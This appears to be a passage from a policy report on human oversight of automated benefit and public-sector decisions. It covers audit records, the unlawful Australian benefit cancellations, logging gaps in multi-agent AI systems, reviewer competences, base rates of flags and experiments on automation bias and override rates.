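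Brandes tested the automatic checks on three invented records, making 164 versions with one deliberate defect each. The basic check compares a record with a template of required sections. It rejected all 51 versions in which a required section was missing and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record that had all its headings but almost no content, with the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge all left blank. Because Brandes chose the defects, these numbers do not predict how often real records would fail.

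Brandes then looked at real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content and to send these statements to a public database. The database's format fully covers four of the ten questions, partly covers two and omits the other four, including how to challenge the decision. Brandes sampled 25 statements from 25 platforms. Only two contained free text that addressed any of the four missing questions. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading.

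The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding and only Brandes checked it, and private platforms made the decisions. But even though a legislature had prescribed the format in some detail, many of the statements name a rule without connecting it to the facts. A benefits letter could easily have the same defect.

The idea is difficult to apply to fixed-rule software. Brandes requires such a record only for "unsettled" matters, and considers an ordinary log enough when the mechanical application of an agreed rule decides the case. The September stop would have looked mechanical to the people who ran the system. But the meaning of "income" was unsettled, and whoever wrote the program had chosen the wrong interpretation. The authority would therefore need a full record of that interpretation, and each log entry would have to point to that record.

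### The Targeted Compliance Framework

An Australian benefits system kept applying an old rule for more than two years after a one-word change to the statute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, reported this after an investigation, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets penalties for unemployed people who repeatedly fail to do required tasks, such as attending appointments. The most serious penalty is cancellation of the payment. The person loses four weeks of income support and has to apply again. The employment department is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments.

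Section 42AF(2) of the social security administration act originally required the authority to reduce or cancel the payment if the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022, the wording changed from "must" to "may". From then on, an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be appropriate for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

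The software did not change. If an official decided that the person had no reasonable excuse, the official recorded the failure and the system automatically cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system did not let officials use the new discretion, and that officials did not try to use it.

A log entry such as "third failure, no reasonable excuse, payment cancelled" would have looked complete to anyone who had the old statute in mind. But a reviewer who started with the provision in force in, say, May 2022 would have found a legal condition that the log had no field for, as with hardship in the invented case.

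According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the agencies made 985 unlawful decisions to cancel payments between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision after the department had decided to pause cancellations.

The department tested the software against its own business rules before each release, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that the tests also covered the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that legislation did not support, but it was unlikely to catch these cancellations because the agency assumed that the automation was lawful.

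Outside lawyers finally raised the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on another matter. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department should have acted well before then.

In late September 2024 the department found another error, which fits Janssen's idea of typing. Under a separate provision, the agency could cancel someone's payment if they did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being notified that they had to. The system counted the 28 days from an earlier notice, which told the person about the original failure, so people had two days less than the law allowed. An entry reading "28 days since notice, cancel" would fit either notice, so a reviewer would need to know which legal type of notice the date referred to.

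The lack of any record of discretion also made it harder for the department to compensate people. It decided to pay only those who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. Reviewers in 2025 therefore had to work out what an official would have decided, in some cases three years earlier, although nobody had made that decision at the time. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. The others could send more information about their circumstances at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered it unfair to put this burden on them after the agencies' error and delay.

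The files were often little help. Most job seekers deal with contractors called employment service providers, whose notes on people's circumstances appeared "minimal and generic" to the Ombudsman's investigators. When Services Australia decided between July and September 2024 that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements, it relied in 61% of cases on information the person had only just disclosed. An official with discretion needs to know a person's circumstances before deciding, and a field for "discretion used" would not provide that information.

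Some problems with the cancellations show up only across the whole set of cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16% of those using the employment service. These figures don't identify a cause, but the disparity more likely arose before the cancellation stage, because the system cancelled payments automatically once an official had recorded the failure. It could have arisen, for example, when providers gave people demerit points or when officials judged their excuses. A system reviewer would have to compare those stages.

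The penalties under section 42AF(2) were still on hold in late October 2026. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) links their return to safeguards that include human involvement in key parts of the decision. Duggan, who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, expects the penalties to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The department says cancellations under the four-week rule resumed on 26 October 2026.

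### AI agents and their separate logs

In both the Australian system and the invented one, a reviewer could find a single point at which the software stopped the payment. Such a point is harder to find when several AI agents share the work. Solozobov considers systems in which one agent splits up a task, delegates the parts to other agents and combines their results. The analysis excludes simpler agents with a fixed set of steps.

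Solozobov rates four kinds of system on six types of evidence, including the context of a decision, its logic, the thresholds it used and any human override. Fixed-rule software produces five of the six without extra logging. A combination of rules and machine learning produces three, machine learning with a human reviewer produces one, and multi-agent systems produce none. These ratings are one researcher's, based on his or her own framework, and nobody has measured them in working systems. The high rating for fixed rules means that a reviewer can reconstruct the rule, but the rule may still conflict with the statute.

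Suppose the benefits office replaced its program with three agents. One fetches the wage data, another summarises the claimant's letters, and the last compares everything with the rules and drafts the decision. The last agent's log could again contain only "income 2,000, limit 1,500, stop". The reviewer would need the first agent's log to find the 24,000 euros, and might need the instructions passed between the agents to find out why it was divided by 12. The summary might also have left out a threatened eviction that the claimant had written about, so the last agent would have had no sign of hardship to consider.

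Each log may also have its own clock, so it can be hard to establish which step came first. According to Solozobov, these logs typically record what an agent did, such as querying a database or changing an entry, but not why it had permission to do so. Because language models can give different answers to the same request, rerunning the agents may not reproduce the decision. Storing the randomness, as Mahale proposes, would help to reproduce it, but would not supply a missing legal category or explain a figure.

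An example from Janssen shows that a reviewer can miss a breach by checking each agent's log separately. In a firm, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk, and neither agent's log shows that. A public authority could face the same problem if one agent is allowed to read medical files for a disability claim and another drafts housing decisions for which the law forbids using medical data. The reviewer would need a record that links what the first agent read to what the second wrote, and that marks the data as medical.

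Janssen lists several places where such a link can break, including the internal workings of a model, a summary that can't be traced to its sources, and a person copying something from one screen to another. This is a serious limitation because agents built on language models often pass information along as summaries. An authority could reduce it by requiring each agent to attach the original passage to any fact it passes on.

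Solozobov argues that the record must also show which agent delegated which task to which other agent. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Brandes draws on, argue that nobody can check a claim such as "a person approves every external email" unless the operator has decided beforehand what the claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them. They also show that records written only by the body under review cannot prove that nothing is missing. A benefits office that wants to show that a caseworker considers hardship before any benefit is stopped must therefore decide which record will show this before the agents start work, and have someone outside the office keep part of it.

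## What must overseers know and be able to do?

Whoever reviewed the September stop had to find the statute in force, notice that the log had no field for hardship, and work out that the program had divided the year's income by 12. Few officials could do all of that alone. The work requires at least six competences, nearly all of which matter as much for fixed-rule software as for AI.

### Six competences

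A reviewer needs to know the governing law to notice what the software leaves out. Someone who knows housing benefit only from the options on the screen will not look for a hardship check that the software doesn't offer. Australian officials were in much the same position when they kept cancelling payments after the law had changed from saying they "must" cancel to saying they "may".

Casework experience helps a reviewer notice odd results. Suppose the claimant had worked in a hotel until the end of the summer term. An experienced caseworker knows that seasonal workers rarely earn the same amount every month, and would wonder about an income of exactly 2,000 euros. Someone without that experience would probably find the figure plausible and move on. Technical skill doesn't make up for a lack of casework experience. Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi (2024), in *Competences and governance practices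 for artificial intelligence in the public sector*, quote a data scientist who could make predictions but did not necessarily know what a prediction meant in its context.

A reviewer also has to be able to read logs, data fields and version histories. Suppose the authority installed a new version of the program at midnight on 1 September, and the log dates the stop to 23:30 on 31 August. Many systems log in universal time, which is two hours behind summer time in Berlin. If this one does, the stop came at 1:30 on 1 September, after the new version was installed, and a reviewer who read the log as local time would examine the old version. Data fields can mislead too. "Income: 0" may mean that the employer reported no wages, or that the employer's report had not arrived.

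A reviewer who does not understand basic statistics will misjudge how often a system's warnings are right. The error can be very large, as the worked example below shows.

An overseer who knows the system's limits knows what it was built for, which data it never receives, and how it tends to fail. If the benefits program has no access to wages earned abroad, a reviewer who doesn't know this will accept a wage figure of zero for a cross-border worker. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a case from Victoria, Australia, in which a child protection worker with no AI training used ChatGPT to help prepare a court report. The worker gave the chatbot confidential details about the family and overlooked that its text played down signs of danger.

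Finally, reviewers need to be aware of their own bias. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns that reviewers may trust a system too much or too little, and may add their own prejudices. For example, a caseworker might accept hardship more readily from claimants who write fluent letters. Awareness is useful only if it changes how reviewers work. A planning officer who knows how persuasive a recommendation can be might read the plans and note a provisional view before opening the AI's assessment. Whether training can reduce automation bias is a question for experiments.

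### What a flag is worth

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 benefit claims, and in 2% of them the claimant isn't entitled to the money. A statistical model flags 80% of those claims for review, and 5% of the rest.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, about a quarter, which surprises many people given that the system flags 80% of wrong claims and just 5% of correct ones. The share is low because correct claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than the wrong claims do.

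A reviewer who misses this will probably read "the model catches 80% of wrong claims" as "80% of flagged claims are wrong", and so expect about 520 of the 650 flagged claims to be wrong. When a file looks fine, the reviewer may be tempted to assume the problem is well hidden, and keep demanding documents or stop the payment anyway. If the reviewer rejects 520 claims, at least 360 people lose money they are entitled to.

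A reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and, after weeks of false alarms, start clearing flagged claims without reading the files. But a flagged claim is still about 12 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, so this would let through many of the 160 wrong claims that the model flagged.

Managers can also compare reviewers' decisions with these figures. A careful reviewer should disagree with about three in four flags, so one who upholds nearly all of them is almost certainly not reviewing them.

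Managers can also be misled by a supplier's claims about the model's accuracy. The model classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so it is 94.7% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, because 98% of claims are correct. A manager should ask what share of the flags is right and how many wrong claims the model misses.

Neither figure automatically applies to other claimants. If the authority used the same model on a group in which 10% of claims were wrong, and its error rates stayed the same, 64% of its flags would be right.

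If staff check only flagged files, no case reviewer will see the 40 wrong claims that the model missed. The system reviewer has to look for them by drawing a random sample from the 9,350 unflagged files. Only about one in 234 of these is wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain no wrong claim about two times out of three. The sample would need about 700 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding no wrong claims in 100 files is therefore not enough to conclude that the model misses none.

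### Lawyers and programmers

Pairing a lawyer with a programmer may not give an authority all six competences. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested a similar arrangement in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into software. Five teams were single computer scientists, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six combined a computer scientist with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some experience in industry, and the law students were in their second or third year.

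Bankruptcy can free a person from debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that generally survive it: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as child support, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would impose "undue hardship". The software had to ask users about their situation and predict whether the provision applied to them. Since one person can have several kinds of debt, it had to assess each kind separately. This part of the statute is undisputed, and people usually consider this sort of rule easy to program.

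Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. One came from a pair of computer scientists and the other from a mixed team.

The teams without a law student mostly misread the statute. Several concluded that people could escape debts from fraud by enrolling in school. Both partners in one pair thought this seemed wrong but decided it was what the text meant. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. In the pair that got it right, the partners had disagreed about how the three kinds of debt were related, and one of them looked it up.

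In the mixed teams, the law students made no errors when they discussed the statute directly. Errors arose as the teams turned the statute into code. Most of the law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner, and these plans had gaps. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud, so a person who also had student loans would get no advice about them. The computer scientists treated the plans as authoritative even when their partner later asked for something else. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The partner replied that any problem must lie in the questions the law student had written, and the team changed nothing. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

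The teams also had trouble with "undue hardship", which resembles the hardship condition in the housing-benefit case. Of the nine teams without a law student, six repeated the phrase and left users to judge for themselves, two copied a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out. The law students all recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams then made the courts' tests stricter so that a computer could apply them. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. This is worrying for public benefits, because a lawyer who helped to write the software may have knowingly narrowed a discretion to make it programmable, and a reviewer who reads only the finished rule would not know that.

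Hardly anyone seemed to realise how unreliable the tools were. Escher and colleagues asked 19 computer scientists and six law students whether court clerks without legal training should record the software's output as the official outcome of cases. Fifteen of the computer scientists agreed, but none of the law students did.

In the mixed team that succeeded, each partner learned some of the other's subject. The law student asked what the program files did and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. The computer scientist asked questions about court decisions, and the answers led them to change the design.

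This is one team, so it is only weak evidence of what works. One of the six mixed teams succeeded, as did one of the nine others, which is too few to show whether adding a lawyer helps. The participants were mostly students working for a few hours on a single American statute, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large, well-funded projects. No team consisted only of lawyers, but the law students who understood the statute and still submitted faulty tools are fairly good evidence that legal knowledge is not enough to spot an error in software. The computer scientists are stronger evidence that technical knowledge isn't enough either.

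The mixed teams' division of labour also exists in government. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, reports that lawyers in French agencies write a detailed specification and programmers code from it, often without going back to the statute. The paper proposes that lawyers and programmers work in pairs on one document, with each piece of code next to the provision it implements. The programmers would write the code and the lawyers would check it as it was written. The paper is promoting its own language, but such a document would help a later reviewer, who could see at once which line of code was meant to express "in that month".

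### How much of the model must a reviewer understand?

With fixed-rule software, a reviewer has to understand the rule in the program, such as the division by 12 in the September case. Somebody has to read the code, though a caseworker can ask a programmer to explain it.

People disagree about whether reviewers need to understand statistical models. Cobbe and colleagues think a reviewer can check whether a decision took account of the right factors without understanding the model's mathematics. They also argue that many problems start outside the model, for example in the purpose for which an authority uses it or in mistaken assumptions about what it can do. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal these problems. They add that models are difficult even for technically literate people, because the mathematics doesn't correspond to human reasoning. If so, hardly anyone could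 satisfy a rule that every reviewer must understand the model's inner workings. They accept that explanations of models can be useful, for example in helping engineers to improve the models.

One official interviewed by Medaglia and colleagues thought that people who work with AI in the public sector must be able to "look into the motor of the car", because otherwise they would not understand how a model becomes biased or how to fix it. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, and Levitina points out that an authority may be unable to provide it if its own reviewers can't understand the system.

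Whether overseers need technical knowledge of the model depends on their task. A case reviewer looking at a flagged claim has to decide whether the claimant met the legal conditions. The reviewer can determine this from the wage data and the statute, and knowing the model's weights would add almost nothing.

Suppose a system reviewer suspects the model of using postcodes as a stand-in for nationality. The reviewer can compare how often the model flagged correct claims from each nationality. If the rate is 5% overall but 12% for one group, the reviewer has shown that something is wrong without looking inside the model. But the comparison doesn't show whether postcodes are the cause, or whether removing them would help. To find that out, someone has to test the model with altered inputs or retrain it, which requires the sort of knowledge the official had in mind.

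An authority therefore needs access to people who understand its models, but not every caseworker needs that expertise. Case reviewers need to understand the system well enough to explain to a claimant which information it used and what its output means, and to recognise when to ask a specialist.

### Which roles need which competences?

The table divides the six competences between a case reviewer, a system reviewer and a senior manager, such as the head of the benefits office.

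| Competence | Case reviewer | System reviewer | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | The conditions, discretion and hearing rules for this benefit | The same, plus how the provisions changed and how programmers interpreted them | The legal basis for the system, and when a change in the law requires new software |
| Casework | Own experience | Regular contact with caseworkers | Enough to know how long a proper review takes |
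| Logs, fields and versions | Reading one entry and tracing each value to its source | Searching many entries and comparing versions | Which records exist and how long the authority keeps them |
| Statistics | What share of flags is right | Sampling and error rates for different groups | Which figures to ask for, and why accuracy alone can mislead |
| System's limits | Known failures and missing data | Testing for new failures | Which uses to forbid |
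| Own bias | Forming a view before following the output | Looking for errors where the system raised no flag | Attachment to a project the manager approved |

A team can share the specialist parts of this work. An office may need only one person who can search the logs, one statistician, and one lawyer who researches how courts have interpreted "income". Sharing the work helps because few people are trained in both law and computer science, as *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) notes.

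Other parts can't be shared, because people only ask for help with a problem they have noticed. Each case reviewer needs to know that hardship is a legal condition, that a zero may mean missing data and that most flags may be false. A reviewer who doesn't know this will close the file instead of calling the lawyer or the statistician. Nobody can delegate awareness of their own bias either, although a colleague may spot it first.

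The specialists' skills must also overlap to some extent. When the law student left the testing to a partner, nobody checked whether the program did what the law student meant. A lawyer who reviews benefits software should be able to run a case with a known legal outcome through the program and follow the path to the result, but doesn't need to write code.

An authority can't assume that it already employs people with the right skills. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a unit that handles disciplinary cases in the health department of Brazil's Federal District. Its staff had to draft legal decisions and track limitation periods, but many had trained in health, and the department had no dedicated post for someone with legal training.

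### European competence frameworks

The most detailed European list of competences for AI in the public sector comes from a report by Medaglia and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. They reviewed 48 documents, held a workshop with 40 experts, and interviewed 19 people in seven public organisations, including the city of Amsterdam and Italy's social security institute. Of the 56 competences they list, 25 are technical, 16 are managerial, and 15 concern policy, law and ethics. The list also separates attitudes, practical skills and factual knowledge.

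The framework is about adopting and using AI, so it only partly fits oversight. The closest match is auditing, which Medaglia and colleagues describe as checking that a system complies with standards for design, performance and liability. They cite a proposal by the consultancy Deloitte for an "algorithm auditor" with skills in machine learning, programming and data analysis. This role resembles a system reviewer with a strong technical background. The list also includes specialised legal expertise, data quality assessment and a critical view of what technology can do, but it does not include reading a log.

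Some of the attitudes on the list could hinder an overseer. A "positive attitude towards AI" and a willingness to take risks may help someone launch a project, but are less obviously useful to someone who has to decide whether to stop it. The managerial part also contains no factual knowledge, because none came up in the documents or interviews. A manager who scored well on that part might still not know why most of the flags raised by a model with 94.7% accuracy can be wrong. The list records what experts and officials consider important, so it can't show which competences help reviewers find more errors.

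Later European frameworks are mostly broader. The Joint Research Centre (2025) updated DigComp, its framework of digital competence for the whole population. The European Commission's *Passport of core competencies* (2026) covers public administration jobs in general and is meant to help governments plan recruitment and officials move between countries. *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats skills, along with infrastructure, governance and funding, as something an administration needs in order to adopt AI faster.

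*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), by the think tank Interface, is meant to help employers meet the AI Act's duty on AI literacy. It sorts staff into three tiers according to what they do with AI. Everyone needs a general awareness of its risks, and people who have to use AI in their jobs must also be able to check its output. People in the top tier, who operate or oversee high-risk systems, must be able to recognise malfunctions and detect bias, and must know when and how to override the system. Their employer would assess and document their competence at least once a year, or whenever the system changed.

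The framework would suit a benefits office quite well, particularly the reassessment after each change. However, it mentions legal obligations only in general terms, and it would not apply to the program that stopped the September payment if that program does not count as AI. An authority would have to add the law governing the benefit and extend the framework to its fixed-rule software.

It is also unclear how to assess an overseer. Levitina wants organisations to set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character, and to review their performance. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest that authorities write requirements for user training and certification into their contracts with suppliers. But Interface advises against certificates for now, because nobody has yet validated a suitable test.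 It cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general public. Interface seems right that the test should come first, because without one that separates good reviewers from poor ones, a certificate mainly proves that someone took a course.

### What recent surveys measured

Several measurements from 2026 describe how public employees use AI, but they are of little help in judging how well anyone reviews it.

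*Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland. AI use was common, but respondents gave it an average of 4.5 out of 10 for trust. The score alone doesn't show whether low trust makes people check the output more carefully or whether they use it despite their doubts.

The American training programme InnovateUS has a much larger sample, of more than 106,000 questionnaires that public employees completed before a course (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). About half of the employees had never used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and 19% of those were unsure whether they were allowed to use it at work. InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 people in AI, design and data analysis. Reboot Democracy calls the findings on their confidence after training encouraging, but leaves open whether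 the training changes their everyday work or improves services. Confidence is a doubtful sign of competence, because many of the computer scientists in the bankruptcy study would have let their faulty tools decide court cases.

Gomes went beyond self-reports and used official records. After a 20-hour AI course, average case-processing time fell by 18.2% in the health department's unit. In the internal control unit for the economic development department, it fell by 50%, and the number of technical reports rose by 85%. Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both units, which is a reason for caution in crediting the course with these gains.

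In the second unit, staff had to put every AI-assisted draft through a three-step human review. But the figures measure speed and output, not how many errors the review caught. Processing could be faster whether reviewers were checking drafts better or approving them after a quick look. To tell the difference, the unit would have had to slip in some drafts with known errors and count both the errors reviewers found and the correct passages they wrongly changed.

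## How well do human reviewers catch a system's errors?

Two numbers describe how well a person reviews a system. The *detection rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the *false-override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes. Both are needed because someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know which outputs were wrong. In most studies of public decisions they don't, so they measure how often people follow the system instead.

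### Civil servants and a teacher's score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school, a role that ordinary citizens can hold there. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two.

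For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

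| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they tested as a greater readiness to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gives the same advice. Among members of the public, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the human consultants.

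About nine in ten participants went against the score, so most also avoided automation bias in the broader sense. But the task made this easy, because the contradicting evidence was only a few words long and was in the same table as the score. A caseworker looking at the September stop would have to open the wage data to find any contradiction. It is also unclear who was right in the experiment, because no teacher was really the worst. A participant could reasonably trust a score with 95% accuracy over one colleague's remarks, so the 4.8% is not a rate of missed errors.

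The civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select families for checks, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants brought up the scandal themselves. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. The distrust was probably a reaction to the news, and it may have faded since.

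The second and third experiments also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Among 792 members of the public, all of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 8.6% followed it when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name.

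This result is weak evidence that people apply an algorithm's advice selectively. It is statistically significant only in a test that assumes the effect could go in just one direction (p = 0.04, against 0.08 in the usual test). Most of the difference also came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score, where the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% among those who believed an algorithm had. The gap between those two groups could also be due to chance. The civil servants did the opposite and followed the score less often against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they accept that some may have given the answer they thought proper.

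Evidence from real decisions is more worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson (2018), who analysed Kentucky court records after the state made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions. Judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants but override similar scores for Black defendants. In the Dutch scandal, tax officials checked every flagged request by hand. The data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory, so the human check had not corrected the bias.

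### Advice that people distrust can still change decisions

In a Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals mostly disregarded an AI system but still discriminated more because of it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were not public officials, but many officials make similar choices between applicants.

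The applicants were 528 real people who had already completed two tasks. In one they added up numbers for five minutes, and in the other they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which also used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

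The professionals followed the two systems at the same rate, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues found no automation bias and describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take advice from software.

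But the advice still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. A small effect on each choice adds up over thousands of choices, but only a system reviewer is likely to notice it.

The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic AI despite the warning. Their pay depended on performance, which the generic AI predicted more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own tests). This is the conflict of duties that Sterz and colleagues describe under "fitting intentions". The 13 professionals interviewed later tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

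### Permit decisions with known errors

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring detection, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence permits, with the relevant Dutch law in front of them. Most were master's students preparing for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough officials.

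Participants decided some sets of cases without software. In others they saw a suggestion, either from fixed-rule software whose rules they could read or from a machine-learning model with an estimate of its certainty. In both settings, half of the suggestions were wrong. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| | No software | Machine learning | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
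| Inexperienced participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Experienced participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Participants counted as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch permit or visa, as the international students had, so they knew the procedure as applicants.

These averages allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. Inexperienced participants with the machine-learning model made about 6.9 wrong decisions. Even if all of these came from accepting wrong suggestions, the participants corrected about 8.1 of the 15 wrong suggestions, or 54%. The same calculation gives at least 82% for experienced participants with fixed rules. The true rates could be higher, because some wrong decisions may have come from rejecting correct suggestions.

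People who could consult the law caught more than half of the errors, and perhaps most of them. The errors ranged from obvious to complex. Few participants caught them all, even though the researchers had left out contested cases.

Participants did better with the software than without it, even though its yes-or-no suggestions were right half the time and so contained no information about the right answer. Something else must have helped, such as seeing the legal rules on screen, seeing the certainty estimate, or having a second opinion to compare with their own. The experiment therefore can't show how much good advice helps or bad advice harms.

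### Child-welfare teams in the field

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, hardly ever changed their minds because of a risk score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Children with the top score had a 35% chance of removal, compared with less than 5% for those with a score below 9.

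Teams with access to the score first discussed the report and formed a view, then looked at the score and made the final decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider an allegation of physical abuse that it had meant to close for lack of information. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass new concerns about sexual abuse to colleagues already working with the child. A statistical test showed no association between the scores and the decisions.

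A team's reaction depended on whether the score matched its own judgement. When it did, the caseworkers moved on, and the researchers never saw them question the score. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, because they had to choose between investigating and not investigating. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score contradicted their judgement, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to alcohol, or lacked information about the circumstances.

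Some of these objections were sound. The tool used no information from the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Others were guesses. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. The county had given everyone three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

These teams were clearly not rubber-stamping, since they spent 12 minutes on an average report and kept to their own view. We don't know whether they were right, because nobody established which reports deserved an investigation, and the score predicted removal from home instead. Questioning only unwelcome scores is still a weakness in a reviewer, because it misses every error that the person and the tool share.

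In Northampton County, a risk score changed supervisors' decisions, apparently for the better. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

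Rittenhouse (2026) studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-protection workers choose which allegations to investigate. After its introduction, the gap between Black and white children narrowed in both investigations and removals from home, whereas selective adherence would be expected to widen it.

The results in the two counties may have differed because staff saw the score at different times. Supervisors in Northampton received it with the case records, whereas teams in Douglas saw it after they had already reached a view. But the tools, the staff and the stage of the case also differed, so this is only a guess. Better outcomes in Northampton also do not prove that supervisors caught the score's errors. If a score is right often enough, people will do better on average by following it more closely, even if they also follow its mistakes.

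### How to read an override rate

Few authorities will have data as good as these, but many can count how often their staff change the software's output. This override rate is easy to misread. In the invented example below, reviewers in each of two offices override 1% of decisions.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the software | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 1,000 |
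| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 80 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 940 |

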